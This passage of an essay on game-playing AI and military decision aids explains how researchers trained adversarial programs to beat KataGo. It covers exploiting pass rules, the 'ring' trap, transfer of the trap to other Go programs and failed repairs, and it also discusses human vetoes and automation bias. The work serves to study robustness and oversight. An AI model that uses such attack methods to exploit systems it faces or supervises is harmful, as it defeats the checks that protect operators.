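Speed is much harder to separate from strategy in video games that run in real time. In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and fights across a partly hidden map, with about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at any moment. DeepMind's program for this game, AlphaStar, surprised the professional Dario Wünsch with strategies he had not thought of. Grzegorz Komincz, another professional who played it, realised how much of his own game relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. AlphaStar made few careless mistakes, which is a real advantage but comes from steadiness and requires no new idea about how to play.

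According to Scharre, programs in such games are practically unbeatable in small fights if nobody limits their speed, because they can dodge enemy fire. They can also follow the whole map at once, while a person has to look at one part of it. Developers often slow the programs down to make the match fair, but the programs still handle small groups of units better than people do. This strength may have held back their strategy, since Scharre reports that they seemed to rely on small fights at the expense of long-term planning. He explains that learning programs often settle on a mediocre strategy if it is easier to discover than a good one. A win by AlphaStar is therefore weak evidence that its plan was good, because its skill in fighting might have let it win with a worse one.

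OpenAI Five was a team of five programs that played Dota 2. Its developers gave it a 200-millisecond delay to match human reaction time, but it still answered attacks faster than people could. Its members also struck the same target at the same moment with exactly the damage needed to destroy it, which human teams know is desirable but cannot do reliably.

Other habits look more like strategy. Human teams usually divide the map and stay put, whereas the programs changed places often. They also attacked constantly, and one opponent said he felt under pressure throughout the game. A human team could try both, but constant attacking works much better for a team that wins most of its fights through timing. A human team that attacked as often without that timing might lose more games. The programs were also good at judging when a badly damaged character could risk attacking, which takes both a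 sensible idea about risk and very exact calculation.

A human team would probably also have struggled with the poor line-up that the audience once chose for the programs, but the programs can be faulted for not changing their tactics. OpenAI Five had trained on a reduced version of the game, with some characters and actions left out, and a plan that had worked thousands of times there was a bad one for the new team. It had learned how to win with certain characters but had not learned, or not well enough, how to choose tactics for an unfamiliar team.

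Military buyers may care less about this distinction than players do. Scharre observes that gamers consider superhuman speed unfair, while an army would welcome it, and that officers will more easily trust a program whose advantage they can see. An officer can test a faster reaction with a stopwatch, but has no similar test for a sacrifice that is supposed to bring an advantage a week later.

### Game-playing AI in 2026

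In chess and Go, no person now has a realistic chance against the best programs in ordinary play. The StarCraft and Dota results date from 2019, so they are weak evidence of what a system built in 2026 could do. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, looks back on move 37 as the sign that AI was ready for scientific problems, and treats Go as already solved. In 2016 Redmond hoped that professionals would one day be able to study with AlphaGo at home. They can now do this with KataGo, although amateurs have found ways to beat it.

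## How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and players have used it to practise and analyse their games since 2019. With a few hundred simulations per move, it plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program built only to defeat KataGo. This attacker won 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but it lost to one of the researchers who built it, who was a novice at Go.

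### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against fixed copies of KataGo, which did not learn from their losses, rather than by self-play. The attacker began with random settings, so its first opponent was an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version. Once it could beat the newest one, the researchers gradually let KataGo search further ahead, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

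The attacker used a tree search much like AlphaGo's, except that on KataGo's turns it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. It therefore looked for moves that work against KataGo, whether or not they would work against other good players. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has roughly this much access.

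Their first attacker won by exploiting the scoring rules used for computer Go. It took one corner and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo, far ahead by its own estimate, passed. The attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under those rules, the scattered stones meant that KataGo's territory did not count. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

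This could have been the end of it, as with Eurisko's unhittable ship once the organisers had changed the rules. But the researchers trained again, this time against the patched KataGo, and the new attacker won by capturing stones, which is how anyone wins at Go. It beat the unpatched version too:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
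| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search clearly helped KataGo, but at 10 million simulations a single move takes over an hour on a very good home computer. The researchers also went back to five games that KataGo had lost at a million simulations and gave it a billion simulations at its last chance to save each game, but it chose a losing move in all five.

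Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about one million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo. The attacker is a terrible Go player. The novice author beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The researchers also let the public play it on an online server for a month, and the server ranked it as a beginner after more than 2,300 games. Its opening moves are so poor that in one game KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10. The attacker wins only if its opponent falls into one particular trap, which people rarely do.

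### The ring

Stones in Go do not move once placed. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the whole group comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point touching it. Players therefore closely track how many empty points a large group has left.

A Go expert on the team analyzed one typical game. At move 20 the attacker began a small square of four stones that looked dead. KataGo surrounded them, as a person might, and its own stones gradually formed a ring. From move 74 the attacker spent more than 100 moves surrounding this ring from the outside. The ring was now trapped between the attacker's stones inside and outside it, and was running out of empty points next to it. Until move 189 KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it played elsewhere. The attacker captured the whole ring and won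 the game. In such games KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

David Wu, who created KataGo, hypothesizes that the network judges a group by passing information from stone to stone. On a ring, this information returns to where it started, and the network may count the same empty points again, which would make the ring appear to have plenty of room. In a test consistent with this, researchers changed a single stone to break the ring while leaving the position otherwise almost the same, and KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Complete rings are rare in ordinary games, so self-play gave KataGo little practice with them. When one did occur, its opponent had the same weakness and was unlikely to punish the mistake.

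### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, one of the authors, studied the attacker's games until he could set the trap himself. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts him one level below the top amateur ranking. He then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against his main opponent, JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the server. According to *Human games*, the record on the project's website, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 simulations per move.

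Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and finally nine extra stones, and won every time. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. For comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a head start of two stones. He had studied the program for months, and many experts had said that even one win would be a success. The two men faced different versions of the program, but that can't explain a gap of eleven stones between a professional champion and an amateur. Pelrine only needed to know one thing that the program gets wrong, whereas Shin, who won the deciding game with calm, solid play, needed to be nearly as good as KataGo.

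### Exploitability

Poker's measure of exploitability applies to any game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For a strategy s, it is

E(s) = max<sub>t</sub> u(t, s) − v

where

- u(t, s) is what an opponent who uses strategy t wins from s on average;
- max<sub>t</sub> means that we take the opponent's best choice among all possible strategies;
- v is the most that the opponent could be sure of winning, on average, against perfect play.

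In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and v is zero because neither side has an advantage. Suppose a program randomly plays rock 50 percent of the time, paper 30 percent and scissors 20 percent.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |
| Paper | 50% | 20% | +0.3 |

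The best reply is paper, so the program's exploitability is 0.3. A program that played each move a third of the time would have an exploitability of zero.

Now suppose that every opponent the program met in training played paper less than a quarter of the time. The program comes out ahead against all of them, however they divide their other moves between rock and scissors. After a million games, its record looks excellent. Then it meets someone who always plays paper, and it loses about 30 points in every 100 games. This weakness didn't show in the record because no earlier opponent had played paper often enough. The newcomer is not a strong player, and would lose every game to someone who always plays scissors.

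Go has a similar circle, in which an attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and even a novice beats the attacking program. Some researchers had argued that such circles become less common as players get stronger, so a program as good as KataGo should have been unlikely to lose to a weak one.

Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly, because Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. A trained attacker's results set a lower limit, because at least one opponent does that well and others may do better. A failed attack proves much less, because the researchers may not have found the right opponent.

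### The same weakness in other programs

The researchers also tried the attacker on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, built by other teams. It had never trained against either, and it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the attacker loses to beginners. People using the ring by hand did much better. Players other than Pelrine have also used it to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

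Different people wrote these programs, but they all used self-play, tree search and a similar kind of network (probably, in the case of FineArt, whose code is secret). This matters for Hill and Blair's proposal to have several independently built AIs check one another. Suppose that each of three programs misjudges one position in 100. If their errors are unrelated, all three will misjudge the same position only once in a million. If all the errors come from one shared flaw, all three will misjudge it once in 100, and the second and third programs will catch none of the first one's errors. An enemy who knows about the flaw will also try to create those positions. Before 2022, someone could have had several of the best Go programs evaluate a ring and mistaken their agreement for strong evidence that it was safe.

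### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 percent of KataGo's practice games from ring positions he had picked by hand. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the new version playing with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against that version, and the attacker's win rate rose to 47 percent at 4,096 simulations. It still captured a ring, but now built it elsewhere on the board.

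In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair after more training, along with two other defences. One was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against the result. The other was a Go program built from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that, unlike KataGo's, does not build up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. They then trained new attackers against all three defences.

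| Repair | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 simulations per move |
|---|---|
| Hand-picked ring positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

All three attackers won with rings, which varied in size, location and the stones inside them. These variations look minor to a person, but a program that had learned to deal with one version often failed against the next. The third result also makes it less likely that KataGo's type of network is the cause, and the researchers now suspect self-play. Combining both types of network may still help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that such a network recognises rings better, although Tseng and colleagues describe it as still vulnerable.

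Another attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It got the December 2023 version of KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a place where the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This worked in 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations, but much less often when it searched further.

Training a program to resist a specific known attack takes fairly little computing power, and new attacks then need more computing power for each win. But the version that went through nine rounds of repairs became worse at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of its games to the KataGo it had started from. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

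Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if there is no moment at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a much better result. None of the repaired programs met this standard. An amateur who takes over against the ring only has to capture the few stones inside it in time, and can practically always do so. A human veto would have saved the game here, although it would have blocked a good move at AlphaGo's move 37. But the definition assumes that an all-knowing observer picks the moment to intervene, and a real supervisor has no such help. If he waits for KataGo's own estimate of its chances to fall, he will usually be too late, and if he overrules the program whenever a move looks odd to him, he will lose many games that it would have won.

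The attack on the May 2024 network seems to be the latest published test of this kind on KataGo, so later versions may be harder to beat. Results from other games since then have been mixed. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker became harder to exploit as self-play went on. Opponents trained to beat it won about 1.0 units per round early in its training and 0.25 later. *GARIP* (2026) finds that plain self-play does badly in games where strategies cycle, as they can in rock-paper-scissors when a program learns to play more paper, then more scissors, then more rock. Tying the program to a running average of its earlier play helps in such games, but in a board game without these cycles, the program trained by plain self-play was harder to exploit.

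The fighting-game results in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) look more like those for Go. Opponents trained against one fixed program beat it in more than 90 percent of matches. Training against varied opponents made programs harder to beat, but people could still beat them fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks well.

### Past opponents and future enemies

KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself, and the public had used it for three years, before anyone is known to have exploited the ring. That experience was good evidence that KataGo would beat the next opponent of the usual kind, but poor evidence about how it would do against someone who had studied it to find a way to win. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) gives a smaller example from a card game. Two programs that were almost equal when they played each other came out 28 points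 apart against opponents trained to exploit them, although the researchers made only one such test of each defence.

An enemy in war is more like Pelrine than like the opponent KataGo trained against. Such an enemy has every reason to look for the plan that planning software handles worst, and doesn't need to be good at anything else. Even 500 wins in exercises against officers who follow doctrine would be weak evidence that the software could beat an enemy who knows that doctrine and has a copy of the software.

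Human commanders can be exploited too. Deception has always been part of war, and poker programs now learn to exploit the mistakes people tend to make. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes one that trains partly against deliberately flawed players modelled on common human types. It would therefore be unfair to reject a program merely because someone can beat it. It is better to compare the program with the person who would otherwise make the decision, which is also the idea behind the human-robust standard.

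But a program's weaknesses are easier to find and exploit than a general's. The attacker needed a million games against KataGo, far more than anyone could play against a general. Every copy of a program also has the same flaw, while an army's officers differ, and one of them may see what the others miss. A person who falls for a trick will probably be more careful the next time, whereas the trick will keep working on a fixed program until someone retrains it. (*AlphaExploitem* assumes that its flawed opponents never adapt, which makes people look easier to exploit than they are.) Keeping the software secret helps only partly, since Pelrine learned the trick from games against KataGo and then beat Leela Zero with it.

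An enemy would find it harder to discover and exploit such a weakness in war than in Go. He can't rehearse a campaign a million times without a realistic simulator, and a trick that works in the simulator may fail in the field. How far a commander should trust the software therefore depends on what the enemy knows about it. KataGo is a much better choice than any human professional against an opponent who has never heard of the ring, but the professional is the better choice against Pelrine, who knows how to use it.

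## What people gain from a stronger machine's advice

People can learn a stronger program's unfamiliar moves and play better themselves, or they can improve its decisions by catching its mistakes, as anyone who knows about the ring could do for KataGo. Chess and Go provide good evidence that people learn from stronger programs, although in Go it took months or years. There is much less evidence that people improve a stronger machine's decisions, and on average they seem to make those decisions worse.

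### Chess ideas from inside AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether top players can learn ideas that appear in a machine's games but not in human ones (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They extracted such ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles.

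In one of their positions, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue by capturing a pawn or piece there with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but AlphaZero calculates that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

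AlphaZero has no written list of such ideas. Each layer of its neural network turns a position into a long list of numbers, and the researchers looked for patterns in those lists:

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, slightly different in strength, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something there late in its training.
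2. For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred and several that it rejected.
3. They looked for a set of weights, v, for which v · z<sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sup>−</sup> at every step, where z<sup>+</sup> and z<sup>−</sup> are the lists for the preferred and the rejected continuation. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Of all the weights that worked, they chose those with the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero.

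Suppose the lists had three numbers instead of 16,384, and the preferred continuation led to (2, 5, 1) and the rejected one to (4, 3, 1). The weights (0, 1, 0) give 5 for the preferred continuation and 3 for the rejected one, so they pass, which shows that the preferred plan increases the second number. The weights (1, 0, 0) give 2 and 4, so they fail. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

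This produced many candidates, most of them useless. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues used an early version of AlphaZero as a student, choosing one that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest, and this filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then checked whether they could rebuild each remaining candidate more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. They discarded those they could not as insufficiently new, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. The second filter can only show that an idea is missing from human games, and grandmasters may know some of these ideas and reject them.

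### The four grandmasters

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
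| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were missing. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour looks like a wasted move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later, which would otherwise lose the game.

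Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and it is hard to claim more from four people. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. The researchers also suggest that the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have provided a useful comparison, like the one the researchers used when they taught the student program. The scoring also assumes that AlphaZero is right. That is usually safe in chess, but a similar test on KataGo in 2021 could have taught Go professionals to ignore a ring of stones.

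An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but rejected it for another. A commander could likewise reject a good plan that her own staff had considered.

### Professional Go after 2016

Go provides far more data, because professionals have recorded their games for decades. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game, where people seem to learn most from AI. A move's grade is

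100 − (winning chance after KataGo's choice − winning chance after the player's choice)

with both chances in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's gives 52, the grade is 97.

The grades hardly improved for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and strong programs became publicly available. Players also began trying new sequences earlier in the game, as measured by the first move that produced a sequence not found in the records.

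These new moves also became much better. Before AI, they were about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, so professionals had some reason to distrust unfamiliar moves. After AI, the new moves improved by about 1.1 points and the others by about 0.6, which narrowed the gap to 0.1. These differences are small for a single move, but they can add up over the thirty moves each player makes in the first sixty.

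The players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which time almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Those moves improved too.
- They looked at replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred sequence, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. Those replies also got better.
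- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the records, as if these had been played just before 2016. Human players still appeared more inventive afterwards.

So memorising can't be the whole explanation. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI caused the change, but a natural experiment makes it more likely. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of the research on AI and elite players, describes Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

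The improvement was fairly slow. According to the same review, a free program was released in early 2017, and within a year the quality of professionals' moves had risen by a little over half a percentage point. The gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years, and younger players improved more than older ones. These were full-time experts who could use the program to analyse any position as often as they liked.

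Learning from a program may also make people less useful as a check on it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human Go players choose the same move as a Go program. This is progress if the program is right, but a professional who has learned to judge positions from KataGo may share some of its mistakes. Shin and colleagues could not detect those mistakes because they used KataGo to grade the moves.

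### Human-computer teams in chess

In 2005 the chess website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could use any help, including computers and other people. Several grandmasters entered with strong chess programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. They were much weaker than the grandmasters they beat, but they were good at comparing the programs' suggestions and deciding which lines of play the computers should examine more deeply.

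Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, made the tournament famous. He concluded that weak players with a machine and a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players with a machine and a worse method. People have often cited this as proof that a human and a computer together will beat either one alone.

The advantage of teaming people with programs seems to have faded as the programs improved. In 2005, programs still misjudged some kinds of position that people understood, so a team could gain by knowing when to distrust them. Today's programs are hundreds of rating points stronger and make far fewer mistakes that a person could catch, so a player who overrules one usually plays a worse move.

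Human-computer teams still compete in correspondence chess, where the international federation lets players consult programs and they have days for each move. At the top level, the great majority of games now end in draws, so a person's guidance rarely brings a win against an opponent with similar software. The large advantage that two amateurs had in 2005 has become hard to find. The draws don't prove that people add nothing, because chess may be a draw when both sides play well, and some players may still use their computers better than others.

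An officer whose planning software often makes mistakes she can recognise is in the position of the 2005 amateurs. If the software rarely makes such mistakes, she is closer to a player overruling a modern chess engine.

### The average result of working together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for this pattern outside chess by combining over 100 experiments, which reported more than 300 comparisons. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

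Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary (their standard deviation), with a small correction for small samples. An effect of −0.23 is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would beat about 41 percent of the results the stronger partner achieved alone, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

The average combines two opposite results. Adding the AI helped when people were better than it, but adding people made the result worse when the AI was already better. This fits the history of chess, where human help was valuable until the programs became too strong to benefit from it.

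Vaccaro and colleagues used a strict standard, under which a person may do better with AI than before and still fall short by doing worse than the AI alone. A hospital or army that will never let a machine decide alone might reasonably be satisfied with the improvement. The experiments also cover many kinds of task and AI systems that existed by early 2024, so the average of −0.23 should not be applied to a particular headquarters in 2026. The change of sign is probably more useful than that average.

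### Following wrong answers

People who work with a machine can lose the benefit of its advice if they also accept its mistakes. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this at the Wharton School in three experiments with 1,372 people, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

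Some of the questions came with a correct AI answer and others with a faulty one. Shaw and Nave found a large difference in participants' accuracy between the two, with an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.81, which is about the same as the gap between 70 and 30 percent correct. Using the AI also made people more confident, even when they had just made an error, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that she has checked anything.

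The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that participants accepted 80 percent of the wrong answers, but another press summary gives 73 percent.

In the second experiment, time pressure generally hurt people's performance, and a correct AI made up for some of the damage. A faulty AI lowered accuracy whether or not people were short of time, so removing a deadline is not enough to make them check the AI's answers. In the third experiment, the researchers paid participants for correct answers and told them how they had done. The results improved, but faulty AI answers still did harm. People were more likely to follow the AI if they trusted AI more, scored lower on reasoning ability, or enjoyed thinking less.

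These were short puzzles whose answers anyone could check with a little arithmetic. An officer reviewing a campaign plan has more training and far more at stake, but she finds it much harder to tell whether the plan is wrong.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine the same problem in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and the air-defence systems of the US Army and Navy. They define automation bias as relying too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. They argue that this bias weakens the user's control, and warn that it can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious errors.

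Accidents are good evidence that a failure can happen, but they don't show how often people rightly follow a system or correct its errors, because investigators rarely study those cases. The report's remedies are training, better design and organisational rules. CSET's summary says these measures can work, but that mishaps remain possible, especially when people are under stress, and that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error.

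### Hesitating over advice

People can also be too slow to use good advice. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, about an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered participants a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The participants immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room. The AI therefore gave them one more source of advice to assess before they trusted it.

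The participants were technology and regional experts, not the leaders who would make such decisions. They had no working system, and nobody could score the assistant's advice, so the workshop cannot show whether their caution would have led to a better outcome. But their questions were reasonable, because they had no record of the assistant's performance and no experience of its mistakes.

One expert in the same discussion had the opposite worry, that an analyst might hesitate to contradict an AI, and compared having one at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the pressure to agree to be strongest when time is short. A group might therefore ignore an unfamiliar system and later defer to it once it has a good reputation, without ever learning to tell its good advice from its bad.

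They suggest using such an assistant to challenge the plan leaders already prefer, or to check that leaders have considered the main alternatives. This takes more time, but it lets the group benefit from an unfamiliar idea without adopting the machine's whole plan.

### When a veto helps

A simple calculation shows why review can help with one machine and do harm with another. Suppose that a reviewer replaces every plan she rejects with one of her own. Her veto changes the success rate by

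h · (1 − q) · d − (1 − h) · q · f

where

- q is the share of the machine's plans that would succeed;
- h is the share of her own plans that would succeed, which we assume is the same whether the machine's plan was good or bad;
- d is the share of the machine's bad plans that she rejects;
- f is the share of its good plans that she rejects.

The first term counts the failures she turns into successes, and the second counts the successes she turns into failures. With invented numbers, and her own plans succeeding half the time, the results are as follows:

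| Machine alone | Bad plans she rejects | Good plans she rejects | Success rate with her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 80% | 20% | 85% |
| 90% | 20% | 5% | 89% |
| 90% | 80% | 5% | 92% |

In the first two rows she judges plans equally well. She greatly improves the weak machine's results but makes the strong machine's worse, because the strong machine produces few bad plans for her to catch and many good ones for her to reject by mistake. In the third row she accepts nearly every plan, which does less harm than rejecting a fifth of the good ones but still doesn't help. She improves the strong machine's results only in the last row, where she catches most of the bad plans and rarely rejects a good one.

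Plans that look wrong to her are a harder case, because she may be unable to tell the good ones from the bad. If she rejects the same share, r, of both, the formula simplifies to r · (h − q). Her veto then helps only if her own plans would succeed more often than the machine's in those situations. Fan Hui could not say why move 37 was bad, so his first reaction gave little reason to think he knew better than AlphaGo. An amateur who has studied the ring can point to the stones that KataGo is about to lose. A veto is much more likely to help when the reviewer has a specific reason like this, or information that the machine lacks, such as news that the enemy has destroyed a bridge.

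The calculation treats all failures as equal. If one bad plan could destroy an army while most good ones gain only a little, a commander may be right to reject several good plans to prevent one disaster. An enemy who exploits the software's weaknesses also lowers q, which makes a human veto more valuable.

Study can raise d and lower f at the same time, whereas trusting the machine more or less usually improves one and worsens the other. Extra minutes to decide may not be enough, since Shaw and Nave's participants followed faulty answers even without a deadline. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend practice with the system before a crisis, including on the kinds of problem it handles badly. Officers could use that practice to study plans that looked wrong and learn which ones succeeded and why. Go professionals needed more than a year of such study to get most of the benefit, and a commander in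 a crisis may have only a few hours.

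## AI fighter pilots, from simulator to aircraft

A commander may have hours to study a strange plan, but a single pass in a dogfight (a close-range fight between aircraft) lasts a few seconds, so nobody could approve a program's moves one at a time. People have to control the program beforehand, by choosing what to reward it for and what to forbid. The US military has tried this with AI pilots, first in a simulator and then in a real jet.

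In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams, from large defence contractors to a firm of four people, had spent less than a year teaching programs to fly simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one, guns-only fights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is an account by the organisers, who ran the contest at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). Heron Systems, a Maryland company of about thirty people, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4 in the last round. Its program then fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. The program won 5–0, and according to the Center for Public Integrity, Banger never fired a shot.

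One later article gives the score as 15–0, but DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) and a Johns Hopkins APL press release both give 5–0. The larger number may combine three 5–0 wins, though this is only a guess. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), which describes Lockheed's program, reports that all four semi-finalists could play a best-of-five match against a weapons-school graduate. Lockheed's program also won its match 5–0.

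### Why the program attacked head-on

The simulator had no bullets. It took health away from an aircraft whenever the opponent pointed its nose within one degree of it from between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500

where d is the distance in feet. If an undamaged aircraft has a health of 1, perfect aim destroys it in the following times:

| Distance | Damage per second | Time to destroy the opponent |
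|---|---|---|
| 2,500 feet | 0.2 | 5 seconds |
| 1,500 feet | 0.6 | 1.7 seconds |
| 500 feet | 1.0 | 1 second |

A program lost if its health reached zero or if it flew below 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues mention no penalty for a collision.

Heron trained its program by reinforcement learning, with a simple reward based mainly on the angle and distance to the target. The company's vice president, Brett Darcey, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the program had 31 years of simulated flying time. It practised in a league similar to the one DeepMind had used for AlphaStar. According to Tech Monitor, Heron's lead machine-learning engineer, Ben Bell, said after the match that the final version had trained against 102 other programs with different rewards, networks and ways of flying.

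Nobody at Heron told the program to attack head-on. Darcey thinks the tactic began when all the programs in the league had become good at ordinary dogfighting, in which each side tries to get behind the other. They could no longer get a steady shot, and many fights ended in draws. Then the programs that fired while the two aircraft were flying straight at each other started winning again.

The damage formula shows why this works. Suppose the aircraft approach each other at a combined 1,250 feet per second, or about 850 miles per hour, and so cross the whole gun zone in two seconds. A program that keeps perfect aim down to 500 feet does exactly enough damage to destroy an undamaged opponent in one pass. If it turns away a quarter of a second earlier, at 800 feet, it does only 77 percent of that damage and the opponent survives.

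Something similar decided the match between Heron and Lockheed. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed's program, found that it had scored 7 percent more hits than Heron's, but from farther away. It seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet to get into a better position for the next pass, while Heron's kept attacking. In most fights Lockheed's program didn't survive the first exchange, and Heron's finished with only a little health left. The Lockheed team suspected that its program had learned tactics suited to long fights because the team had multiplied every aircraft's health by ten in training to give the program more shooting practice.

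Human pilots know about head-on gun attacks and have good reasons to avoid them. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Heron's program sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, whereas pilots in training normally may not fly directly at each other or come within 500 feet. These rules prevent accidents, but they also reflect a danger in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck his own engine. Unlike Fan Hui, who could not explain why move 37 was bad, any fighter pilot could have explained the objection to this attack, which the simulator did not include.

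### Aim, information, risk and tactics

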